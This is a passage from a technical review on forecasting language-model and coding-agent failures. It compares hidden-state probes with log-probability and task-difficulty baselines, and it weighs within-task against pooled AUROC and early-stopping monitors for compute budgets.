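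The history of the margin, which is the gap between the two most likely tokens, can matter as much as its current value. *HALT* (2026) treats the log-probabilities of 20 tokens at each position as a time series. Its features include the entropy among the alternatives to the chosen token and sudden changes in how close the strongest alternative is. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) finds that the spread and extremes of token entropies contain information that their average does not. For example, ten tokens with an entropy of 0.2 each have the same average as nine with zero and one with 2.0, but only the second sequence has a point at which the model was very uncertain. The paper's score needs one pass and no hidden states, and it outperformed other methods with the same requirements on eight question-answering benchmarks. Average entropy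 is therefore a weak baseline for evaluating a probe.

The text and difficulty stages test explanations of the probe's performance more than practical alternatives to it. A strong text classifier is itself a language model and takes far more compute to run than a linear probe. If the classifier matches the probe, the probe may still be the better monitor, but we can no longer conclude that the hidden states contain something absent from the text. Difficulty is often unknown for a new task, so a monitor may have to rely on the probe to estimate it.

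### Early forecasts of the final answer

The largest reported gains come from studies with baselines that use few features. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, tested Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion parameters, on 1,500 competition problems, half easy and half hard. A probe on the hidden states of the four most recent reasoning tokens predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens. At eight tokens, a baseline combining next-token entropy and length reached 0.59, more than 0.21 below the probe. The gap was 0.39 at around 32 tokens.

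When every run is cut at the same token, prefix length is the same for all of them, so the baseline can rank them only by entropy. A gap of 0.39 from a probe that scores around 0.8 implies that the baseline scores about 0.4, which is worse than chance. The wider gap at 32 tokens may therefore reflect a poorly fitted baseline more than a better probe.

The baseline has no measure of difficulty either. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. From these figures, a predictor using only the easy or hard label would have an AUROC of 0.77. The probe detects more than this label, because after four tokens it still had an AUROC of 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones. But problems also differ in difficulty within each half, and David generated only one answer per problem, so the data cannot show whether the probe detects a run that is going wrong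 or a problem that the model usually fails.

The token limit is another complication, because 566 of the 1,500 runs were unfinished when generation stopped at 512 tokens. If David counted unfinished runs as wrong, the probe was partly predicting which runs would be long. Kirin found the same problem in a test on school mathematics, where only 60.6% of answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that could be scored were correct.

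Kirin built up the baseline as described above. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. It had to use a few facts and rules to classify a statement as true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers to each question and read the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response. Kirin counted only runs that had not yet stated an answer, and fixed the main analysis before generating the data.

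| Questions | Baseline | AUROC of baseline | AUROC with hidden states | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 599 | Log-probabilities | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| 1,164 new ones | Log-probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| The same 1,164 | Log-probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
| The same 1,164 | As above, plus the hidden state at the end of the prompt | 0.709 | 0.758 | 0.049 (0.008 to 0.089) |

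The question features are prompt length, the number of proof steps needed, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option is correct. Adding them reduces the gain from 0.153 to 0.053, and the interval then includes zero. Part of the drop may come from the corrected method of combining predictors, because the two rows with only log-probabilities still use the old method. The new questions produced only 59 wrong answers among the 735 in the test, so small changes matter. When Kirin varied an arbitrary detail of how the questions were split for cross-validation, the interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 versions.

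The bottom row of the table adds information from the model's state before it began the response. The first 48 tokens of the response still add about 0.05, so the signal doesn't come entirely from the prompt.

Kirin also compared pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. Among 73 held-out pairs from 43 questions, the probe favoured the correct answer in 74% (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for log-probabilities and question features. Difficulty is the same within each pair and can't explain the gap, which makes this the best evidence so far that a probe can add to log-probabilities early in a run.

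However, the visible text was about as informative. A simple classifier based on word frequencies picked the correct answer in 75% of the same pairs, and a fine-tuned language model did so in 72%. Much of the probe's signal also concerns timing. The wrong answer came earlier in 185 of all 237 such pairs. The probe favoured the correct answer in 76% of those and 52% of the rest, so it may mostly detect runs that are about to commit to an answer too quickly. A hazard model with separate events for right and wrong commitments could test this. If a higher probe reading raised both hazards equally, it would predict when the model answers but not whether the answer is right.

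The within-question result has not yet appeared in other tests. On school mathematics problems, the probe favoured the correct answer in 53% of 253 pairs. With a closely related version of the model, it did so in 57% of 102 pairs. Both intervals include 50%, the chance level, but are too wide to rule out a useful effect.

Neither David nor Kirin recorded where an error occurred. Their probes predict whether the final answer will be correct, so a run that corrects an earlier mistake counts as a success.

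### Readings taken after an answer or an error

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) ran the nested test with likelihood-ratio statistics in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, though not for first errors. Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence. It then saw its answer again, judged whether that answer was correct, and gave a second answer. The probe used the hidden state at the line break between the repeated answer and the instruction to check it.

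| Outcome predicted | Cases | AUROC without probe | AUROC with probe | Likelihood-ratio statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own verdict on its answer | 7,223 | 0.908 | 0.983 | 1,100.0 |
| Whether it changes a wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.901 | 0.931 | 237.7 |
| Whether the changed answer is right | 856 | 0.475 | 0.605 | 9.5 |

The baselines include the answer's log-probability and the stated confidence, and the baseline for the verdict also includes whether the answer was correct. The statistic of 1,100 is very strong evidence that the probe adds information about the verdict, but the verdict is a poor indicator of errors. The model accepted 68% of its own wrong answers, so a probe that predicted the verdict perfectly would miss those errors.

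The result for changed answers is closer to a forecast, because the probe reading comes before the model writes its second answer. It is also much weaker, with a log-likelihood gain of about 0.006 per case, compared with 0.076 for the verdict. The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B showed a similar pattern, with an AUROC of 0.679 for the probe alone and 0.575 for the baseline. Kumaran and colleagues argue that reading a complete answer lets the model evaluate it in a way it could not while writing it, much as a person may recognise a wrong name without recalling the right one. If so, probes should improve once the answer is complete, and their scores then will overstate how well they can predict beforehand.

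Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found an even sharper difference between detecting an error and predicting its effect. They planted wrong intermediate results, such as a value off by one or ten times too large, in arithmetic problems of two to four steps. In all five model configurations, a probe separated contexts with a planted error from clean ones with an AUROC of about 0.99. The best of the output signals, which included entropy, margin and log-probability, scored between 0.57 and 0.69.

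A planted error does not always lead to a wrong final answer. Among the contexts that contained one, the same probe predicted which would lead to a wrong answer with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than chance. A probe can therefore detect planted errors almost perfectly and still be unable to predict which of them will lead to a wrong answer. The hidden states may still contain that information, since Goel and colleagues trained the probe to detect planted errors, not to predict failure.

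The comparison with output signals also leaves out the log-probability that the model would have assigned to the planted number itself. It uses only the tokens that the model generated after the error. A model that can do the arithmetic would probably have given a wrong number a low probability, so this measure might have detected many of the errors. The 0.99 is irrelevant to a hazard model anyway, because a run with an error in its context has already left the risk set.

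### When the output is almost enough

Unlike David, Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what a probe finds is already in the output probabilities. They gave Qwen3 models a set of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half contained one change, such as a negation, that made them invalid. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

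The model's probabilities were much more informative than its answers. The margin, which is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", was positive for all conclusions but usually higher for the valid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the cut-off between "yes" and "no" raised the accuracy to 81.0% without access to hidden states. A hazard regression makes this kind of correction automatically, because its constant and coefficient are fitted to the data.

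| Qwen3 model | AUROC of margin | AUROC of probe | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 (0.057 to 0.096) |
| 4B | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 (0.001 to 0.019) |
| 8B | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 (0.000 to 0.019) |

Villuri and colleagues trained each probe on 29 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and resampled whole structures to compute the intervals. These comparisons are careful, but they test the probe against the margin without combining the two, so they aren't nested. A combined predictor could do better than either alone. In Kirin's experiment, the baseline and the hidden states scored 0.681 and 0.683 separately but 0.734 together.

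This result is compatible with the earlier argument that log-probabilities don't show which tokens are wrong, because every question here has the same two possible answers. With some labelled examples, an observer can learn that an unusually low margin for "yes" means "yes" is probably wrong. Entropy doesn't show which answer is favoured, since it is the same for 0.7 on "yes" as for 0.7 on "no". A baseline for questions with fixed answers should therefore include the probability of each option. In free text the possible tokens change at every position, so there is no fixed margin to learn from, and a probe may have more to add.

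The probe also adds more when the model can only partly solve the task. On short mazes, where the 0.6B model had to judge whether a stated final position was correct, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a difference of 0.118. On longer mazes both were close to chance, at 0.538 and 0.581. The small differences for the larger models therefore may not carry over to tasks those models find hard.

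Some useful information remains even for the 4B model. It answered 82 of the 1,200 questions incorrectly, and the probe was right on 63.4% of these, or about 52. The probe was wrong on about 30 questions that the model answered correctly, so following the probe would raise accuracy only from 93.2% to 95.0%.

When the models had to write a conclusion themselves, hidden states gave no advantage. For the 4B model under strict scoring, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. Most wrong answers were fragments, recognisable from the text. Before the answer began, four measures of difficulty predicted correctness better than any probe on new kinds of problem. All these experiments test whether a single answer is correct, not where an error occurs in a longer text. When the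 answer is one word, though, a wrong answer is also the wrong token, so the yes-or-no task directly tests whether a probe can identify that token.

### Probes for individual tokens

Most of these studies make one prediction per answer from a single reading. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model writes. Their labels come from Claude, which used web search to mark names, dates, citations and similar details as supported or invented. The table gives the AUROC for telling invented details from supported ones.

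| Test set | Llama 8B: entropy | Llama 8B: linear probe | Llama 70B: entropy | Llama 70B: linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Short trivia answers (TriviaQA) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The probe does clearly better on long answers, but entropy does slightly better on short answers from the smaller model. This fits the idea that output probabilities are most useful when the answer is short and there are few alternatives. In a long text, a token can have high entropy simply because there are many good ways to continue.

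The comparison favours the probe because the probe is trained on thousands of labelled responses, while entropy is a single number with no training. A classifier trained on the same labels with a history of output probabilities, like the one in *HALT*, would be a stronger baseline. Obeso and colleagues also don't fit a model with both entropy and the probe, so their results show which is better alone but not how much the probe adds to entropy.

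The signal does not seem specific to the model that wrote the text. The team also trained probes that slightly adjust the weights of the model they are attached to. On text from a different model, these probes' AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on their own model's text. As in Kirin's experiment, a capable reader of the text can apparently find much of what the probe finds.

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe of earlier token-level detectors with a small neural network and reports better detection. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) defines its detector on the prompt and the finished text, so it fits the text stage of the baseline. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that hidden-state probes score lower at locating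 individual tokens than at classifying a whole response. It also criticises methods that score each position without accounting for how the signal changes around it.

Detecting an invented name is still different from forecasting it. Obeso and colleagues score each name by its highest-scoring token, so the probe has usually processed part or all of the name when it produces that score. A first-error model would need the probe's score at the token before the name begins, and would exclude text after the first invented detail.

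The labels would also need more checking. In a test with known errors, the labelling system found 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the correct details. If an answer has ten correct details before its first invented one, and the false alarms are independent, the system has an 82% chance of flagging at least one of the ten. The recorded first error would then usually be too early, even though most individual labels are right. A person could correct this by checking the flagged details in order and stopping at the first real error, but this would not find errors that the system missed.

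## Does the probe follow the run in progress or the difficulty of the task?

Most of the scores in the previous section come from comparing runs of different tasks. A probe can do well in such a comparison by detecting hard tasks, even if it can't distinguish a run that will fail from a successful run of the same task. A monitor needs to make that distinction because it has to assess one run in progress.

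*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, by EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues, illustrates the problem with two tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. Suppose a predictor ignores the run and gives every attempt at django-10914 a failure risk of 0.1 and every attempt at django-10973 a risk of 0.9. Pairing each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful runs gives 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the failed run is from django-10973 and the successful run is from django-10914, so the predictor ranks them correctly. The 18 pairs from a single task are ties, which count half, and the predictor ranks the one remaining pair incorrectly. The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.900, but within either task it is 0.500.

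### Pooled and within-task AUROC

Pooled AUROC compares every failed run with every successful run. Within-task AUROC uses only pairs of runs by the same model on the same task. The two are related by

A_pool = w A_within + (1 − w) A_cross,

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same model and task, and A_cross is the AUROC over all other pairs. In the Django example w is 0.18 and A_cross is 81/82, or 0.988.

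In a full benchmark, the share w of pairs that come from the same task is tiny, because each run is compared with runs from hundreds of other tasks. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues found that this share was below 0.07% in every collection of runs they examined. If a predictor improved from chance to perfect ranking on same-task pairs and ranked all other pairs as before, its pooled AUROC would rise by about 0.0003.

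Pooling several models also distorts the AUROC. When *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) assigns every task the same difficulty, it still gets an AUROC of 0.715 because some agents are better than others.

### What an agent's behaviour reveals

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues needed data in which the same model attempts the same task several times. They used these collections, all of them coding tasks except LiveClawBench, which covers ten domains:

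| Collection | Model behind the agent | Runs | Tasks | Model–task pairs with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Three Llama 3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 22.0% |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 27.6% |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 21.9% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 40.6% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,000 | 500 | 34.8% |

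The predictors read the first few turns of a run and use features such as message lengths, error words, repetition and the variety of tools. No task appears in both the training and the test data. The number of turns is the same for every run, because a cutoff at a fraction of the final length would reveal how long the run will last. A published monitor called Automata scored 0.630 when it read the first 25% of each run, but 0.566 when it read a fixed, similar number of turns. A predictor that used only the final length scored 0.614.

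On the SWE-agent runs, the signal grows with the number of turns:

| Turns observed | Runs | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| None (task difficulty only) | 80,036 | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The last row shows a difficulty predictor that uses only the model's failure rate on the task and no information about the current run. It has a higher pooled AUROC than every predictor that uses the current run, but it has no predictive value within a task.

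More than half of the runs have ended by turn 20, so the rows of the table describe different sets of runs, and the change in sample could itself raise the AUROC. Among the 63,657 runs that last at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Because this set of runs is fixed, a changing sample can't explain that increase. The 0.653 at turn 20 has not been checked in this way.

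On SWE-rebench, within-task AUROC did not increase as runs progressed. It stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from turn 2 to turn 20, while pooled AUROC was about 0.66. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the same runs after 20,000 tokens, when 88% of those still going had already run a test and 33% had edited code. They fine-tuned a small language model on pairs of one successful and one failed attempt at the same task, so that recognising difficulty could not help it. Its within-task AUROC on new tasks was 0.50 (interval 0.48 to 0.51). A simpler model based on counts of actions reached 0.56 after 60,000 tokens, but by then only 23% of the runs were still going.

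The strength of the agent may explain why the two collections differ. After ten turns, within-task AUROC on the SWE-agent runs was 0.636 for the smallest Llama model and 0.569 for the largest. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC tended to fall as capability rose (correlation −0.66), from 0.832 for the weakest model to 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The values for single models are noisy because LiveClawBench has only 1,000 same-task pairs, about 59 per model.

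LiveClawBench also shows that the current run adds little once the task's history is known. The failure rate of the model's other attempts at the task gave a pooled AUROC of 0.894, and adding features of the current run raised it to 0.923. These features cover the whole run, so a monitor that uses only the first turns would presumably gain less.

One cannot check how well this combined predictor does within a task, because the task's failure history leaves out the run being scored. At django-10914, one attempt failed and nine succeeded. Leaving out the failed attempt gives an estimated risk of 0, while leaving out a successful one gives one failure in nine, or 0.11, so the failed run looks safer than all the successful ones. Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that a history computed this way always has a within-task AUROC of exactly 0.

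### What hidden states add

The hidden states might contain information that visible behaviour does not show. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues tested this on the Latent Programming Horizons runs, in which two open models each attempted the same 500 tasks ten times. The records include the exact tokens the models processed, so the researchers could replay each run to the end of turn 1, 3, 5 or 10. They trained linear probes on hidden states from four layers, taken at the last token the model had written. To save memory, they excluded runs above 16,000 tokens, which left 142 tasks with both outcomes for Laguna-XS.2 and 174 for Qwen3.6.

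The probes' average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. After correction for multiple tests, one combination of turn and layer was above chance for Qwen, at 0.551, and none was for Laguna. Probes could also recover the length of the text from the hidden states almost perfectly and identify the software repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00. On the Laguna runs, three measures of length so far (the token position, its logarithm and the turn count) beat the best probe in pooled AUROC at every checkpoint, by 0.03 to 0.09, but were at chance within tasks.

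A result near chance rules out only effects large enough for the test to detect. The standard error for Laguna was 0.0193, so the true within-task AUROC would have to be 0.554, or 2.80 standard errors above 0.5, for the test to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The researchers conclude that values of 0.554 or more are ruled out and that 0.53 remains possible. The first claim is slightly too strong, because the test would still miss a true value of 0.554 one time in five. The 0.554 threshold also assumes a single test. If the correction covers all 16 combinations of turn and layer, the threshold rises to about 0.573.

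In regression terms, 0.554 is a small effect. If readings are normally distributed with the same spread in failed and successful runs of a task, it corresponds to a coefficient of 0.19 per standard deviation. A reading one standard deviation higher than in another run of the same task would then multiply the odds of failure by 1.2. The Laguna result is therefore evidence against a strong linear signal in the first ten turns, but there could still be a weak signal, a nonlinear one, or one that appears later in the run.

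How one trains the probe may also matter. When almost all the variation in outcomes lies between tasks, a probe trained on all runs together learns mainly what distinguishes tasks and could miss a faint sign of a failing run. Bulut examined this for mathematical reasoning, using 128 problems and 256 responses to each from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A probe on the first four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, almost the same as the 0.84 that David reported for a similar probe on other models. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong responses, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.496 within problems (interval 0.466 to 0.527).

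Bulut then removed each problem's average hidden state before training, so that the probe could learn only from differences between responses to the same problem. The probe was still at chance after four tokens, but scored 0.556 after 32 tokens (interval 0.522 to 0.588) and between 0.52 and 0.54 later. Most of the signal came from three problems that the model rarely got wrong. In two of these, the wrong responses were four to six times shorter than the right ones, because the model answered without reasoning first. Kirin's within-question result was also strongest where the wrong answer came early.

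Probes do better within a question when they rank several sampled answers. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe that ranked ten answers to each question scored well above chance, though below its overall AUROC on every dataset. Ranking the answers by how often each occurred worked about as well.

These results cast doubt on the early forecasts in *Doomed from the Start*, where probes on two small models scored 0.86 and 0.81 after the first round of TextCraft, a crafting game. Those scores appear to pool different tasks, so differences in difficulty could account for much of them. But weak agents' failures may also be easier to detect early, as they were in LiveClawBench. Only repeated runs of the same TextCraft tasks could distinguish between these explanations.

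An agent's stated confidence shows the same pattern. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state at every step how likely it was to succeed. In ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, training raised the pooled AUROC over the first three steps from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, depending on the reward. Within-task AUROC did not detectably improve, but only 15 to 20 tasks in each test had both successful and failed runs, too few to detect a modest gain. In TextWorld, another text game, within-task AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps (interval 0.01 to 0.13).

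### A separate baseline for each task

A hazard model can also compare only runs of the same task. The simplest way is to give every task i its own constant:

logit h_i(t) = α_i + α(t) + β z(t − k) + γ x(t − k).

Giving each task its own free constant resembles the frailty model, but the usual frailty term assumes that a task's difficulty is unrelated to the predictors. A probe that tracks difficulty violates that assumption, and β then reflects part of the difference between tasks. With free constants, β depends only on differences among rows of the same task.

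Estimating hundreds of constants can bias the other coefficients. Beck (2018), in *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effect*, explains that this happens when groups are small, and puts the safe size at about 20 observations per group. Ten attempts at a task yield many more than 20 rows but perhaps only two or three errors, so 20 observations per group may be too few for hazard data.

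Conditional logistic regression avoids the constants altogether. Take the runs of one task that are still in the risk set at step t, and suppose that exactly one of them, run j, makes its first error there. The model asks how likely it was that the error fell on run j and not on one of the others:

exp(β z_j + γ x_j) / Σ exp(β z_m + γ x_m), summed over all runs m of the task still at risk,

with every predictor taken k steps earlier. If eight runs remain, β is 0.8, and run j's reading is 1.5 standard deviations above the seven others, which are equal, this probability is 3.32/(3.32 + 7) = 0.32. With β at zero it would be 1/8. Whatever the eight runs share cancels out, including the difficulty of the task and any way in which its hazard changes with position. *Sparse conditional logistic regression for analyzing large-scale matched data from epidemiological studies* uses the same formula to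 compare each patient with matched people who don't have the disease.

The analyst has to compare probe readings separately at each step, or any reading that drifts upwards will look like a warning. This works well for a ledger with one record per step, but less well for agents, because at turn 12 one attempt may be editing code while another is still reading files.

Both studies of coding agents tried to predict final outcomes from behavioural features, without hidden states, using conditional regression to remove task difficulty from the training. This did not reveal a within-task signal that difficulty had been masking. On the SWE-agent runs, conditional regression reached a within-task AUROC of 0.547 after five turns, hardly better than the ordinary predictor's 0.543. On SWE-rebench, Srinivasan and colleagues got 0.50, with an interval of 0.47 to 0.53.

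### What the restriction costs

A task that the agent always solves or never solves contributes nothing to a conditional regression on final outcomes. On SWE-rebench, this leaves 1,737 of 6,306 tasks. Beck mentions a study of military disputes between states in which this excluded 93% of the data. He shows that ordinary linear regression with a constant per group keeps the groups whose outcome never varies, but averages in a slope of zero for each of them. Removing those groups in his example raised the estimated effect from 0.260 to 0.295.

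The estimate then describes only tasks that the agent sometimes solves. This is the right population for a decision about a single run, because nothing in a run can change the forecast for a task that always fails.

A model of first errors loses less information than a model of final outcomes. If all ten runs of a task go wrong, but at ten different steps, nine of those errors can still be compared with runs that were error-free at that step. A task contributes nothing only if none of its runs has an error or if all its remaining runs go wrong at the same step. The studies above label only final outcomes, so they could not use this information.

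Conditional regression also does not estimate the task baselines, so it gives β but no hazard for a monitor to act on. To keep all the tasks, an analyst can split the probe's reading into the task's average at that step and the run's deviation from that average, and give each its own coefficient. A large coefficient on the average and one near zero on the deviation would indicate that the probe follows task difficulty.

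### How good a monitor has to be

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues measured how useful each kind of information is by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. One policy used no information from the run in progress and chose the next task by its estimated chance of success and average token use. With 2 million tokens on the Qwen3.6 runs, this policy solved 162 tasks on average, compared with 53 when the agent took the tasks in turn. A probe that detects only difficulty could therefore be useful for deciding how to allocate computation.

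Adding a real monitor that could stop runs after five turns did not help. On 250 of the Laguna tasks, it changed the average number solved by between −4.2 and −0.6, depending on the budget, and every interval included zero. The researchers then simulated monitors with a chosen within-task AUROC. Stopping runs began to help at an AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. Under the normal model used above, the odds of failure would have to increase by a factor of about 4 per standard deviation of the monitor's reading to reach 0.84, and about 8 to reach 0.93. The early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

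These thresholds depend on the setting. They rose to between 0.90 and 1.00 when the simulated monitor made most of its mistakes on hard tasks. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help at budgets from 2 to 10 million tokens and began to help only at 25 million. A small budget probably goes mostly to easy tasks, which leaves few failing runs to stop.

Restarting a suspicious run from scratch does no better than letting it continue. Srinivasan and colleagues stopped runs whose scores were below the median after 20,000 tokens and gave a fresh attempt the rest of a 75,000-token limit. This solved 41.5% of tasks on SWE-rebench, compared with 46.2% when every run continued. In one setting the predictor beat random restarts by 2 percentage points, but almost all of that gain came from which tasks had their runs stopped, not from picking the worse run of a task. Restarting can help when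 the new attempt keeps the abandoned run's work. In a test of FailFast–RestartSmart that they cite, restarts that kept the earlier edits raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarts from scratch reached 66.8%.

*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports savings from a much weaker signal. Its monitor had an AUROC of about 0.62 on SWE-bench Verified, yet it cut the cost per solved task by 4.5% and kept 99% of the successful runs. That saving is relative to running every task to completion, whereas the threshold of 0.84 to 0.93 applies to a system that already chooses its tasks well. Stopping work on a hard task lowers the cost per solved task even if the monitor detects only that the task is hard. Liang and colleagues have one run per task for each agent, so their data can't show how much of the saving comes from detecting difficulty.

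## Can a probe tell when the error will come?

A probe could rank runs of the same task correctly and still not indicate when an error will occur. Suppose an agent works out sums in its own text in some runs instead of calling a calculator. Those runs have a higher hazard at every step, and a probe that picks up the choice of method gives them a high reading throughout. In other runs, the reading might be ordinary at first and rise a few steps before a mistake. Only this late rise would show that an internal change precedes the error. Both patterns produce a positive β in the hazard regression, so β alone does not distinguish them.

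### Starting level and later change

The analyst can separate the two by entering the reading at the start of the run and its change since then as two predictors:

logit h(t) = α(t) + β₀ z(0) + β₁ [z(t − 1) − z(0)] + γ x(t − 1).

Here z(0) is the reading at the end of the prompt, and β₀ and β₁ replace the single β. In the table, run A's reading starts two standard deviations above average and stays there. Run B's reading starts at the average and jumps by two standard deviations after step 9. The hazard at an average reading is 0.01.

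| Coefficients | Run A, step 5 | Run A, step 15 | Run B, step 5 | Run B, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β₀ = 0.8, β₁ = 0 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| β₀ = 0, β₁ = 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.048 |
| β₀ = β₁ = 0.8 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.010 | 0.048 |

Fitting a single β means assuming the bottom row. All runs of a task share a prompt and therefore z(0), so β₀ reflects only differences between tasks and cannot be estimated if each task has its own constant. Taking the starting reading at the end of step 1 instead lets it differ between runs of the same task, but the risk set then begins at step 2.

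A positive β₁ can also come from noise. Suppose each run's risk never changes, the true coefficient is 0.8, and the readings have a reliability of 0.7 with independent noise. The regression then gives a β₀ of about 0.66 and a β₁ of about 0.33, because the starting reading measures the risk imperfectly and a later reading improves the estimate.

To test whether a probe's reading changes shortly before an error, the analyst can enter readings from several earlier steps into the hazard model together. If the risk is constant and the noise in the readings is independent, readings from one, two, four and eight steps back are equally good evidence and get roughly equal weights. If the reading changes shortly before an error, the latest one gets most of the weight. Neighbouring readings usually share some of their noise, which makes the weights unequal even when the risk is constant. The analyst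 can estimate this effect by simulating constant-risk runs with the same amount of shared noise.

### How early the signal appears

The best-known evidence for an early signal comes from Yuan and colleagues, whose probe scored 0.787 using only the hidden state after the first reasoning step. They describe this as 98% of the performance on the full run, which was 0.800 on the same 89 runs. It is 83% of their headline figure of 0.953, which came from 200 problems. The 95% interval for the first-step score runs from 0.634 to 0.840, which is too wide to establish whether later steps add much. A probe on the last step alone scored 0.754.

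Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model conceals an error it has detected, because their text classifier scored much lower, at 0.59. Length and the density of numbers also did not differ detectably between right and wrong runs. But the classifier uses only word frequencies, and a stronger method might find more in the text. The two scores may also come from different runs, because the paper lists the 0.787 once with 89 runs and once with 200.

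They also say that the signal is present before any error appears in the text. But they did not locate the errors, so some first steps may already contain one. When the first step has no error, a high probe reading indicates that the run is risky but not when the error will occur.

The probe's readings develop differently in different models. With Qwen2.5-3B, the gap in readings between wrong and right runs was widest at the first step, at 0.41. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the run. The growing gap looks more like a signal of when the error will come, but without error positions, it could reflect mistakes the model had already written.

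Yuan and colleagues checked whether the probe only detects hard problems by comparing right and wrong runs on the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, readings were 0.55 standard deviations higher on wrong runs, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 if readings are normally distributed with equal spread. For the 14B model, the difference was 0.13 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54 under the same assumption. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, readings were lower on wrong runs, though not significantly. Each comparison rests on between 13 and 24 problems, and the probe was applied to finished runs.

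In Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, a probe predicts whether Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B will solve mathematics problems. Half of the test answers were correct, so chance is 50%. The table gives the accuracy for Llama:

| Problems | End of prompt | Halfway | Complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | 76.4% | 76.5% | 75.9% |
| Chinese school exams | 69.1% | 67.2% | 70.9% |
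| Algebra with answer options | 60.0% | 60.1% | 69.4% |

On olympiad problems, the probe did no better with the whole answer than it did before the first token, as one would expect if it measures the level of risk. For Mistral on the algebra problems, accuracy rose from 67.4% when 90% of the answer was complete to 80.2% at the end, so most of the gain came once the answer was finished.

Both studies used greedy decoding for their main results, so the prompt determined the whole run, including the position of any error. A probe reading at the end of the prompt could in principle reflect a specific later mistake, but neither study tests whether it predicts the mistake's position.

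Kirin's probe, described earlier, partly predicted when the answer would come, not when an error would occur. The link between early answers and errors may be specific to the logic questions, because on school mathematics early answers were hardly more likely to be wrong than late ones.

### Diagnostic or causal?

Yuan and colleagues call their signal diagnostic, not causal, because four kinds of intervention failed to make the models much more accurate. The table shows the main results. The last three rows use only problems that the model sometimes solved.

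| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B: without, with | Qwen2.5-7B: without, with |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the probe's direction from the hidden states, best strength | 53%, 56% | 60%, 64% |
| Pick the run with the lowest reading out of 12, compared with a random pick | 56%, 62% | 72%, 70% |
| Retry and keep the answer with the lower reading | 60%, 60% | 70%, 70% |
| Replace hidden states with those of a correct run | 65%, 35% | 33%, 33% |
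| Mix the two sets of states equally | 65%, 0% | 33%, 7% |
| Subtract the probe's direction, moderate strength | 65%, 65% | 33%, 47% |

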